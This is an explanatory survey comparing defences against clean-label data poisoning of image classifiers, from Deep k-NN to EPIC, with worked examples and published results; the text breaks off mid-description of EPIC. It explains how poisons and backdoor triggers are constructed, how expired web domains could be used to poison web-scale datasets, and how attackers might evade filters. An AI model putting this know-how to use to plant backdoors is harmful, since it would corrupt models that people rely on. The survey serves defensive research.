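# Defences against clean-label data poisoning compared on detection, cost, assumptions and accuracy

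## Clean-label poisoning and the four measures of a defence

In clean-label data poisoning, an attacker adds a small number of altered examples to a model's training data, and every label still looks correct to a person. The resulting model works normally on nearly all inputs but makes errors where the attacker wants them. The attack is possible because developers gather much of their training data from sources they do not control (web pages, user uploads, other people's collections) and rarely have the staff to check every item. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

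Researchers have proposed many defences, including filters that remove suspect examples, altered training procedures, methods that clean the images before training, and votes among several models. Comparing them requires four measures: how well a defence finds the poisons, how much computing it uses, what it assumes about the attacker or the defender, and how much it reduces accuracy on clean data. Interpreting any of these measures requires knowing what the attacker can do.

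### One dog photograph and one fish

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called its features. The last layer draws a flat boundary between classes, such as dogs and fish, in the space of all such lists, called feature space. Pictures of similar things are mostly close to each other in this space. But someone who knows the network can adjust a picture's pixels, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that its features are close to those of a quite different picture.

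Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, the target, as "dog". They cannot alter that photograph, and they do not control the labels. So they take an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base, and adjust its pixels until its features nearly match those of the fish. The resulting image, the poison, still looks like the same dog, so anyone who labels it will write "dog". A network trained on clean data would put the poison on the fish side of the boundary. Training on the poison moves the boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side. The target's features are very close to the poison's, and no training example there is labelled "fish", so the network classifies the target as "dog" too.

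Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called this a feature collision and wrote the search for the poison $p$ as

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $t$ is the target, $b$ the base, $x$ the candidate image and $f(x)$ its features in the layer just before the output. The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the target's, so making it small drags the poison towards the fish in feature space. The second is the squared distance in pixels between the candidate and the original dog, and keeping it small keeps the dog looking like a dog. The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate: a large value buys a cleaner-looking poison at the price of a looser collision. Later attacks mostly replace the second term with a hard limit, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$,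 on how far any pixel value may move. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 8.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network already trained on a large image collection, retraining only its last layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. Tuning an already trained network on new data is called transfer learning. Attacks are usually harder when the network is trained from scratch, starting from random weights. The attack worked in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target. On average, the boundary turned by 23 degrees, while accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The perfect success rate somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the last layer had 2,048 weights with which to fit 1,801 images, so it could fit the poison without fitting the other images any worse.

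When the same team retrained every layer, a single poison failed. The early layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, and the target stayed where it was. The attack needed about 50 poisons, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, to succeed about 60% of the time at getting a bird classified as a dog. Even then, the boundary barely moved, and the target's features crossed it instead. A shifting boundary therefore describes the attack accurately for transfer learning with frozen early layers, but only roughly elsewhere.

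A label check compares each image with its label, so it misses clean-label poisoning, in which the two agree. Older poisoning attacks put a wrong label on the altered image, and Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Narcissus* that a person looking through the data would easily spot such images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, describe a clean-label attack on a security system that classifies images of luggage. The slightly modified images pass an inspection of the entire training set and receive their correct labels. The system does well on its validation data, but later classifies the attacker's own bag as safe.

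The label check misses these poisons only while the changes stay small, though. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created several attacks that their inventors had called clean-label and found plainly visible distortions in some of the poisons, including a cat that had become unrecognisable. They traced the distortions to loose or missing perturbation budgets.

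### What the attacker is after

A targeted attack, also called triggerless, makes the model misclassify one chosen test input, like the fish, which the attacker leaves unaltered. Feature Collision, the simplest form, requires the attacker to know the victim's network, because another network would give the same poison different features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, partly removed this requirement by surrounding the target with several poisons. If the target lies inside the shape that the poisons span, any flat boundary that puts all of them on the dog side must put the target there too. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the target tended to end up near the edge of that shape, where a small difference between networks could leave it outside, so they centred the shape on the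 target. Their method was also about 12 times faster than the earlier one, which took some 17 GPU-hours to make five poisons.

These attacks suit transfer learning. To attack networks trained from scratch, Geiping and colleagues matched gradients instead. A gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the network's weights during training. The ideal poison would be the target itself with the wrong label, but a clean-label attacker cannot insert that. The attacker can instead compute the direction of its push and alter correctly labelled images until their combined push points in nearly the same direction. Training on those images then moves the network towards giving the target the wrong label. The alignment is guaranteed only for the weights on which the attacker computed it, so the attack works only if enough of it remains as the victim's weights change.

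In a clean-label backdoor attack, unlike a targeted attack, the attacker also alters inputs after training. The poisons train the model to give the attacker's chosen label to any test image that carries a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. The attacker can therefore misuse the model on images that did not exist when the poisons were made, but must get the trigger into each input. Correct labels make the trigger harder for the model to learn. If the attacker merely stamps it on pictures from the target class, the network can recognise those pictures by their natural features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that this naive version needed poison in about 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their own attack, Narcissus, computes a trigger that resembles the class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset,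 altering 0.05% of the training data caused the model to give the chosen label to 86% of triggered test images.

Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, kept the trigger the same but improved the choice of images to poison. They put the trigger on the images in the target class that are hardest to recognise, so that it becomes the easiest feature to learn. With a simple patch on 5% of one CIFAR-10 class (250 images), the trigger worked on 31% of test images when they picked the images at random and on 90% when they used a network trained on other data to pick the hard ones. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, hid the attack better by making poisons that do not contain the trigger, so nobody can find it by looking through the training set.

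| Attack | Kind | How the poisons work |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | Targeted | Each poison's features nearly coincide with the target's |
| Convex Polytope | Targeted | Several poisons enclose the target in feature space |
| Bullseye Polytope | Targeted | As Convex Polytope, with the target held at the centre |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | Targeted | The poisons push the weights as a mislabelled target would |
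| Sleeper Agent | Backdoor | Gradient matching for a trigger that never appears in the training data |
| Narcissus | Backdoor | A trigger computed to resemble the target class, from images of that class and other public images |
| Wicked Oddities | Backdoor | An ordinary trigger on the hardest images of the target class |

Indiscriminate attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. Their changes to the images can be just as hard to see, but the damage is much easier to notice because, as Aghakhani and colleagues observe, a developer can always measure accuracy on a private, trusted test set. Souri and colleagues add that the versions built for deep networks often alter the entire training set, which few attackers could do. A targeted attack or a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged (in the Sleeper Agent experiments, it fell from 92.3% to 92.2%), so a good score on ordinary test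 data is no evidence that the training data were clean.

### Getting the poisons in, and the usual test

Clean-label poisoning assumes that an attacker can place images in somebody's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this and estimates what it would cost. Many very large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains on these lists have since expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any image from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images, would have cost 60 US dollars.

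The researchers bought a few domains and counted the downloads they could have tampered with, but they answered every request with an error page and poisoned no data. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this kind of attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted their recommended check, a cryptographic fingerprint of each image that exposes later changes, though they noted that several newer datasets had appeared without one.

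The finding establishes access to the data, but it does not show that a clean-label attack would have succeeded. When the team simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, 1,000 swapped images were enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. However, a domain's owner can swap in any picture, whether or not it fits the caption, and nobody inspects 400 million captions. Correct labels matter most for smaller collections that people do check, and the 60-dollar figure does not apply to those.

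Laboratory tests use much smaller collections and a much larger share of poison. The standard collection is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker typically alters 500 of them, or 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark uses 500 poisons for training from scratch, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For transfer learning, it uses 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the usual threat model, the attacker can alter the poison images within the budget but cannot change labels or other training data, or influence how the victim trains. In a white-box test the attacker has the victim's network itself, in a grey-box test they know only its architecture, and in a black-box test they have neither.

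These details greatly affect the results. Under the benchmark's from-scratch conditions, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of attempts, while Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope each succeeded in less than 3%. Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 85% in white-box transfer learning but 8.5% in black-box transfer learning. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% success for gradient matching in their own CIFAR-10 tests, with the budget doubled to 16/255. Stopping Feature Collision in a network trained from scratch is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack rarely succeeds in that setting anyway.

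The percentage of poisoned data is also a poor measure of the threat. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and attack success varied with no consistent trend. So poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale collection (some 40,000 images, for LAION-400M) is not necessarily a hundredth as threatening as poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10.

### Measuring a defence

The main outcome measure is the attack success rate. For a targeted attack, this is the share of attempts in which the model gives the target the attacker's label. Each attempt needs a fresh set of poisons and usually a newly trained model. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label, which can be estimated from one poisoned model. A 30% rate therefore means that 70% of targeted attempts fail, but for backdoors it could mean that nearly every attacker has a trigger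 that works on about 30% of images. Both kinds of rate should be reported alongside the rate without the defence, for the reason Feature Collision has just illustrated.

Detection is the first of the four measures, and describing it takes three numbers. Recall is the share of all poisons that the defence flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the defence flags. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and how common poisons are.

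Take the standard test, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, and a detector that flags 99% of poisons and 1% of clean images. It removes 495 poisons. It also removes 1% of the 49,500 clean images, which is another 495. Its precision is 50%: every second image it throws away was innocent. Now let the attacker use 50 poisons and leave the detector exactly as it was. It catches 49 or 50 of them and discards about 500 clean images, so its precision falls to 9%. At 0.01% poison, which here means five images, precision is about 1%. With recall $r$, false positive rate $q$ and poisoned share $s$, the general rule is

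$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,s}{r\,s + q\,(1-s)}$$

To get back to 50% precision against 50 poisons, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the earlier rate. Aghakhani and colleagues report that one well-known filter had to discard 5% of the training data to remove the 1% that was poison, a precision of 20%.

The harm from low precision depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. If the defender deletes them, losing 500 clean images out of 50,000 probably does little harm, unless they come mostly from one small class. If a person has to examine each one, checking those 500 takes more effort than any other part of the defence.

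Recall can also mislead, because attack success does not fall in proportion to the number of poisons removed. Souri and colleagues measured an 85% success rate with 500 Sleeper Agent poisons and still 25% with 50. A filter with 90% recall would leave 50 of the original 500, though the comparison is loose because the survivors of a filter are not the set that an attacker limited to 50 would have made. In the dog-and-fish experiment one poison was enough, so even 99% recall would offer little protection if the attacker had planted several hundred. Recall and precision are undefined for defences that flag nothing, such as altered training or voting, so the attack success rate has to be used instead.

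Computing cost is the simplest measure. Multiples of one ordinary training run are a better unit than hours, which depend on the hardware. It helps to separate computation done once, before or during training, from computation repeated for every prediction.

Assumptions are harder to measure. Some are about the attack, for example that the poisons are few, that the changes stay within a certain budget, or that the victim uses transfer learning. Others are about the defender, who may need a verified set (examples that someone has checked) or a network known to be clean. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, object to an early defence that required knowing which test input the attacker was targeting, which no real defender would know. The assumption most often left unstated is that the attacker does not know about the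 defence. Zeng and colleagues found that a simple check for high-frequency patterns caught the first version of Narcissus, but the check was no longer enough once they restricted the trigger to low frequencies. An attacker who redesigns the poisons in this way is called adaptive, and a defence's results against a fixed list of old attacks are little evidence of how well it would work against such an attacker. A certified defence avoids this problem within a stated bound, because it comes with a proof that no attack inside that bound can change a given prediction.

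The last measure is accuracy loss, the drop in clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test data) when a developer applies the defence to data that contain no poison. Developers lose this accuracy whether or not anyone attacks them, and most of the time probably nobody does. Many experiments apply the defence to poisoned data instead. This makes little difference for targeted attacks and backdoors, because the poisons themselves barely affect clean accuracy. Published evaluations report some of the four measures more often than others, and few report all of them.

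### When one defence dominates another

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so there is no reason to choose the dominated defence.

Two hypothetical filters, A and B, both cut the success rate of the same attack from 80% to 5%. Filter A has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, adds computing equivalent to one training run, requires 500 verified images and lowers accuracy by half a point. Filter B has 97% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, adds ten training runs, requires no verified images and lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. A is better on recall and computing, and B is better on false positives, assumptions and accuracy, so neither dominates the other. B would dominate A if its recall rose to 99% and it added only one training run.

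Assumptions complicate this comparison because they cannot always be ranked from weaker to stronger. Needing no verified images is plainly a weaker assumption than needing 500, but a third filter might need no verified images and instead need an upper limit on the number of poisons. Its assumptions would be neither weaker nor stronger than A's, so neither filter could dominate the other, however much its recall or speed improved. A hospital whose radiologists have already checked 500 scans could meet A's requirement with no extra work, but might have no idea how many poisons to expect.

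## Deep k-NN, a filter that checks each label against its neighbours

A Feature Collision poison carries the label "dog" but has nearly the features of a fish. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter that looks for this mismatch between label and features. It runs once, before training:

1. Pass every training image through an already trained network and record its features.
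2. For each image, find the $k$ other images whose features are closest in straight-line distance. The defender chooses $k$.
3. Count the labels of these $k$ nearest neighbours and take the most common one, called the plurality label.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the most common or ties for first place. Otherwise, leave it out of training.

The filter works against Feature Collision because the target's features lie among those of the training fish. The closer the poison's features are to the target's, the more fish surround the poison. An attacker who moves the poison farther from the target to escape the filter also weakens the attack.

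### Two poisons and three neighbours

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the attacker has planted two poisoned dog images, A and B, beside the target. The target is not in the training set, so A's three nearest neighbours are B and two clean fish images. The plurality label among them is "fish" but A's label is "dog", so the filter removes A. It removes B for the same reason.

With $k = 1$, both poisons could survive, since each may be the other's nearest neighbour. If there were a third poison, C, then A could survive even at $k = 3$, because its neighbours might be B, C and one fish, and "dog" would win the vote. Raising $k$ to 5 would add two more fish, and "fish" would win three to two.

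In general, each of $n$ poisons has at most $n-1$ others near it. If all its remaining neighbours belong to the target's class, that class wins the vote whenever $k - (n-1) > n-1$, or $k > 2(n-1)$. Peri and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter $k > 2n$, which allows for one unpoisoned dog image in the neighbourhood. Their example with $k = 3$ meets the first condition but not the second. Neither condition is a guarantee, because if the neighbours came from several classes, "dog" could be the most common label without being the majority. In their experiments, however, the neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes.

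The filter also deletes clean images that lose the vote, such as a fish whose three nearest neighbours are A, B and one other fish.

### The 2019 tests

To test the filter against Feature Collision, Peri and colleagues trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then added 50 poisons, filtered the combined set and tuned the network on what was left. They repeated this with 16 sets of poisons, all of which had succeeded against the undefended model. With $k = 5{,}000$, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and stopped all 16 attacks.

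The Convex Polytope test used transfer learning. The team trained networks of eight designs on 48,000 clean images and fine-tuned them on 500 more, five of them poisoned by the attacker. With $k = 50$, again the size of one class, the filter removed all 510 poisons from 102 successful attacks.

Three simpler filters served as comparisons for deep k-NN. The first deletes the images farthest from their class's centroid, the average of its features. The second, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around the bulk of each class and deletes what falls outside. The third deletes images at random.

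| Filter | Feature Collision: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Test accuracy | Convex Polytope: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 74.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 93.9% |
| Distance from centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 74.6% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 74.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 91.7% |
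| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 74.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 91.3% |

The filter has excellent recall but low precision. In the Convex Polytope test, it deleted about 21 clean images (4.3%) to catch five poisons, so roughly one deletion in five was correct. In the Feature Collision test, it deleted about 300 clean images (0.6% of 50,000), against 50 poisons, for a precision of about 14%.

The 0.6% figure probably also understates how many clean images the filter would remove from new data. The network had already trained on the clean CIFAR-10 data before the team filtered it, and a network groups its training images tightly by class. This network classified only about 75% of new images correctly, so in a fresh collection many more clean images would presumably have had the wrong neighbours. In the other test, the 500 images were new to the networks, and the filter removed 4.3% of the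 clean ones, close to the networks' ordinary error rate of about 6%. A defender filtering new data should expect a loss closer to 4.3% than to 0.6%.

These deletions did little damage to accuracy, which was 93.9% for the Convex Polytope networks after filtering and about 94% with ordinary training. Losing some images may matter little if they are unusual ones. Random deletion removed about as many clean images as the centroid filter and left accuracy two points lower, though it also left most of the poisons in. Peri and colleagues did not report how the filter affects accuracy when the data contain no poison.

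### Choosing k without knowing how many poisons there are

The rule $k > 2n$ depends on the number of poisons, which no defender knows. Peri and colleagues therefore varied $k$ in the Convex Polytope test, where each class had 50 images and the attacker had five poisons. Protection began to level off at $k = 10$, twice the number of poisons, as the rule predicts. Above $k = 50$, the filter stopped the attack on all eight designs. Accuracy fell slightly once $k$ passed 100 and sharply after 200. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class.

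Class size limits how large $k$ can be. In a class of 50, only 49 other images can support an image's label, while a neighbouring class of the same size can supply 50 votes against it. Once $k$ is large enough to include all of both classes, even an ordinary image can be outvoted.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the rule with their stronger attack, Bullseye Polytope, again with 500 tuning images. They averaged the results over 50 targets and eight networks. Unlike Peri and colleagues, they included attacks that would have failed even without the filter.

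| $k$ | Removed, of 5 poisons | Attack success | Removed, of 10 poisons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24.8% | 2.7 | 51.8% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

Recall reaches nearly 100% when $k$ is about twice the number of poisons, with either five or ten poisons. The tie rule, which spares an image whose two neighbours disagree, would explain the dip at $k = 2$. When $k$ is less than about twice the number of poisons, Bullseye Polytope remains much more effective than Convex Polytope. With five poisons and $k = 1$, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, while Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 20.5% of the time. At the recommended $k$ of 50 or more, the difference disappears.

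So setting $k$ by class size replaces one unknown with a milder assumption, that the poisons are few compared with the images in a class. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the images in the target's class. No choice of $k$ helps in that case, because the class has too few images to outvote the poisons.

This condition is milder when there are fewer classes. When $k$ equals the size of one class, the rule covers poisons numbering up to half a class. With ten equal classes, that is 5% of the training data, well above the usual 1%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, it is only 0.05%. Geiping and colleagues altered that share of the training images for one ImageNet network, and their attack succeeded 80% of the time.

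Uneven class sizes cause a related problem. When Peri and colleagues shrank the target's class, frogs, below about 70% of the size of the others, the filter began to miss attacks because there were too few frogs to outvote the poisons. To fix this, they copy the images of each small class until all classes are equally large, then run the filter. This made protection nearly perfect at every size they tried and raised test accuracy by 8% at the smallest sizes. However, they shrank only the target's class. If the poisons were in a small class, the procedure would copy them too, giving each poison identical neighbours with its own label.

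### Labels, features and position

The filter takes the neighbours' labels as evidence, so it needs them to be mostly right. A clean-label attacker cannot change labels, and scattered honest mistakes will rarely swing a count over dozens of neighbours. (The same count can also flag an image that somebody has deliberately mislabelled.)

More seriously, both 2019 tests took their features from networks trained on clean data. That is reasonable in transfer learning, where the suspect data usually played no part in the original training, but a developer training from scratch has no such network. They could train one on the suspect data, filter, and train again, but the poisons would then help to shape the features. The single poison that failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer would have passed the filter harmlessly, since its features had returned to its own class. But *MetaPoison*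 (2020), another clean-label attack paper, describes five successful poisons that did not collide with the target. Training on them instead pushed the target's features towards the poisons' class.

The whole method depends on the assumption that a working poison must lie among images of another class. Feature Collision and the two polytope attacks put their poisons there on purpose. Gradient matching selects poisons by their effect on the network's weights, which doesn't require their features to be near the target's. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisons were spread out like those of clean images. They also ran an outlier filter on data in which 4% of all images were poisons. Of the 500 images it deleted, 248 were poisons, while random deletion would have caught 200. That filter was not Deep k-NN, so the experiment shows only that the poisons did not stand out from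 their class, but a neighbour check keeps images that lie among their own class.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) also conclude in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that the assumption generally holds for the collision and polytope attacks but not always for gradient matching. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports far lower recall in a later test, where the filter caught 31 of 500 gradient-matching poisons. However, that test set $k$ to 500, while the rule calls for 1,000 or more. Peri and colleagues had warned that the filter might be less effective against attacks that do not produce this clustering.

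Even a polytope attack can avoid the assumption if the target belongs to none of the classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets and tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label them "ship". The training data has no flower class, so there are no labelled flowers near the target to outvote the poisons. At $k = 50$, the filter completely blocked the attack on ordinary targets, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a $k$ above 150, which is three times the class size and outside the recommended range. That setting also removed more than 70 of the 500 tuning images, 45 of them clean. Any attacker who wants to get an object from outside the training classes past a classifier has the same advantage.

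None of these attackers was adaptive. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could counter the filter by planting extra poisons close to the existing ones so that they support each other's labels, but they did not test this. With a small $k$, this would take few extra poisons. At $k = 50$ in the 500-image setting, a poison would need 25 others nearby to force a tie and survive, which means poisoning about 5% of the data.

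### One pass through the network and many comparisons

The filter itself needs no training. If a suitable network already exists, computing the features takes a single forward pass over the data. A typical training run makes about 40 passes, each with a backward computation that takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward one, so the feature pass adds less than 1% to the compute needed to train from scratch. A developer who must first train a network to supply the features needs a full extra training run.

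Peri and colleagues give no running times for the neighbour search, but the simplest exact method compares every image with every other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of images. For $N$ images it computes $N(N-1)/2$ distances, which is about 125,000 for 500 tuning images and 1.25 billion for CIFAR-10. Both are easy for a modern graphics processor. A dataset of one million images, 20 times the size of CIFAR-10, would need 400 times as many comparisons. LAION-400M is about 8,000 times the size of CIFAR-10 and would need 64 million times as many, so a search that took one second on CIFAR-10 would take about two years on LAION-400M with the same machine. Approximate search methods skip most of the comparisons and occasionally miss a true neighbour, but they work best when $k$ is small, and a $k$ as large as a whole class may be in the thousands.

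## Filters that look for statistical outliers

Deep k-NN catches a poison when images of another class surround it, so it tends to miss gradient-matching poisons, whose features mostly stay among those of their own class. Four other filters look within each class for examples that differ from the rest. None of them needs verified images or a network trained on clean data, because the defender trains on the suspect data and examines what the network learns. The two oldest, both from 2018, come from work on backdoors with false labels and may not work well when the labels are correct.

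### Spectral signatures

A trigger that reliably predicts a label is useful to a network, so training should amplify it in the features. If so, the images that carry the trigger will all differ from the clean images of their class in roughly the same direction, and they will stretch the class in that direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this expectation:

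1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each class, record the features of its images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred features vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in each class, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisons the defender expects, and train a new network on the rest.

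With $f(x_i)$ for the features of image $i$ and $\bar f$ for the class average, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

For example, a class might contain 90 clean images and 10 poisons, each with only two features. The clean images have a variance of 4 along the first feature and 1 along the second, and the poisons lie 10 units away from them along the second. A group that makes up a share $s$ of a class and lies at distance $d$ from the rest adds $s(1-s)d^2$ to the variance in that direction, so the poisons add 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. The second feature now has a variance of 10, against 4 for the first, so the top direction points towards the poisons. They score about 81 each, compared with about 2 for the average clean image.

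With one poison instead of ten, the added variance is only about 1. The first feature still varies most, so the filter scores every image along that feature. The poison is ordinary there, so it scores close to zero, lower than nearly every clean image.

Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the class that is poisoned and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires a distance of about 8 standard deviations when poisons make up 10% of the class, and about 24 when they make up 1%. The filter can succeed without meeting the condition, as it does with the ten poisons above, but rarer poisons do have to stand out more.

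In the 2018 experiments, the attacker added 250 or 500 images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Each image came from another class and carried a false label and a small trigger. In the eight attacks that Tran and colleagues selected for their main results, the filter left at most seven of the 500 poisons. With 250 poisons, it removed all of them in four attacks and left 57 in the worst case. The two attacks with the most surviving poisons were the weakest, with success rates of 74% and 83% before filtering. This fits the idea that the filter detects whatever the network has learned to rely on. After retraining, the triggers worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than on a network trained on clean data. Test accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0%, against 92.7% for the clean network.

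Tran and colleagues tried simpler statistics, but the length of the feature vector, the projection onto a random direction, and the same procedure on raw pixels did not separate clean and poisoned images well enough. When they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean images more varied, their filter still left no more than six poisoned images.

The defender has to guess the number of poisons. If the guess is too low, some poisons remain. Even a correct guess removes many clean images, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose and must delete images from all of them. With ten classes and $n$ poisons in one of them, the procedure deletes 15$n$ images, of which at most $n$ are poisons, so its precision cannot exceed 6.7%. With 500 poisons, it deletes 7,500 images, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

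### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups and then decide whether one of them is poison. They reduce each example's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers and run k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

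K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a second test. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while the poison group was about as large as the share of the class that the attacker had poisoned. The defender sets an upper limit on that share and treats any smaller group as poison.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how clearly two groups describe the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, though one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as when it was clean.
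- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and then has it classify that group. If it assigns most of the examples to some other class, they are probably mislabelled poisons.

The third test was the most reliable but requires another full training run.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of examples in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels instead put only 58.6% in the correct group. The clustering made no mistakes on photographs of traffic signs or on film reviews. As with spectral signatures, every poisoned example had a false label, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it labelled as a speed limit.

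The poisons made up roughly 10% or more of the class in all these tests. With fewer poisons, k-means has the same difficulty as spectral signatures. In the two-feature class, it would separate the ten poisons from the clean images, but if there were only one poison, it would reduce the spread more by splitting the clean images in half. The two groups would then be about equal in size, so the class would pass.

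Correct labels also undermine the reclassification test. The suspect images in a clean-label backdoor belong to their labelled class, so a network trained without them would presumably give them the same labels, and they would pass the test. Chen and colleagues' quick repair gives each poison its true label and continues training, which took 14 passes over the poisons instead of 80 over the full dataset. This repair fails on clean-label poisons because their labels are already correct.

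### SPECTRE and the need to whiten

Spectral signatures missed the single poison in the two-feature class because the clean images varied more in another direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating how the clean images vary and rescaling the features so that the clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, whitening halves the first feature, which reduces its variance from 4 to 1. The poison raises the variance of the second feature to about 2, so the top direction now points at the poison, which scores about 98.

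The defender does not know which images are clean. If they whiten with the ordinary covariance (the table of how all the features vary together), the poison affects the scale. Both features then have a variance of exactly 1, and no direction stands out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of corrupted points cannot move far, though the defender still has to guess roughly how many points it should discount. SPECTRE then scores the whitened examples with a measure that can combine several high-variance directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which studies models that many devices train together, constructs cases in which filtering fails to lower the share of poison if the defender skips the whitening or uses the ordinary covariance.

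Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely whenever their benchmark attacks had succeeded, including cases that earlier filters could not have detected. But *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE's detection varied by dataset and that it could not separate the poisons at all in a CIFAR-10 test. The paper's setting was unusual because distillation replaces a training set with a few synthetic images.

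### EPIC, which drops isolated examples during training

The first three filters run after the network has finished training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) filters examples during training, using their gradients (how each example would change the weights) instead of their features.

They first examined how many poisons an attack needs. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, the smallest subset they found that could make the attack succeed by itself contained only about 8% of the 500 poisons. When the gradient has very many components, a small change to an image can rarely bring its gradient close to the target's. In transfer learning, only the last layer changes, so the gradient has far fewer components, and about 90% of the poisons were effective.

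Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of effective poisons become isolated early in training, before the network has learned the wrong label for the target. These gradients move away from those of their own class, and they also differ from one another because each poison started from a different base image. They can all move towards the same target and still stay apart because, in a space with many dimensions, several directions can each point partly towards a target and have little else in common.

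The filter, called EPIC, finds these isolated examples with medoids, which are actual examples chosen to represent the others. After a warm-up period, it repeats three steps every few passes over the data:

1. In each class, choose a set $S$ of at most $k$ medoids that keeps the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid as small as possible:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|\le k}\;\sum_i \min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|_2$$

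2. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
3. Permanently drop any medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.

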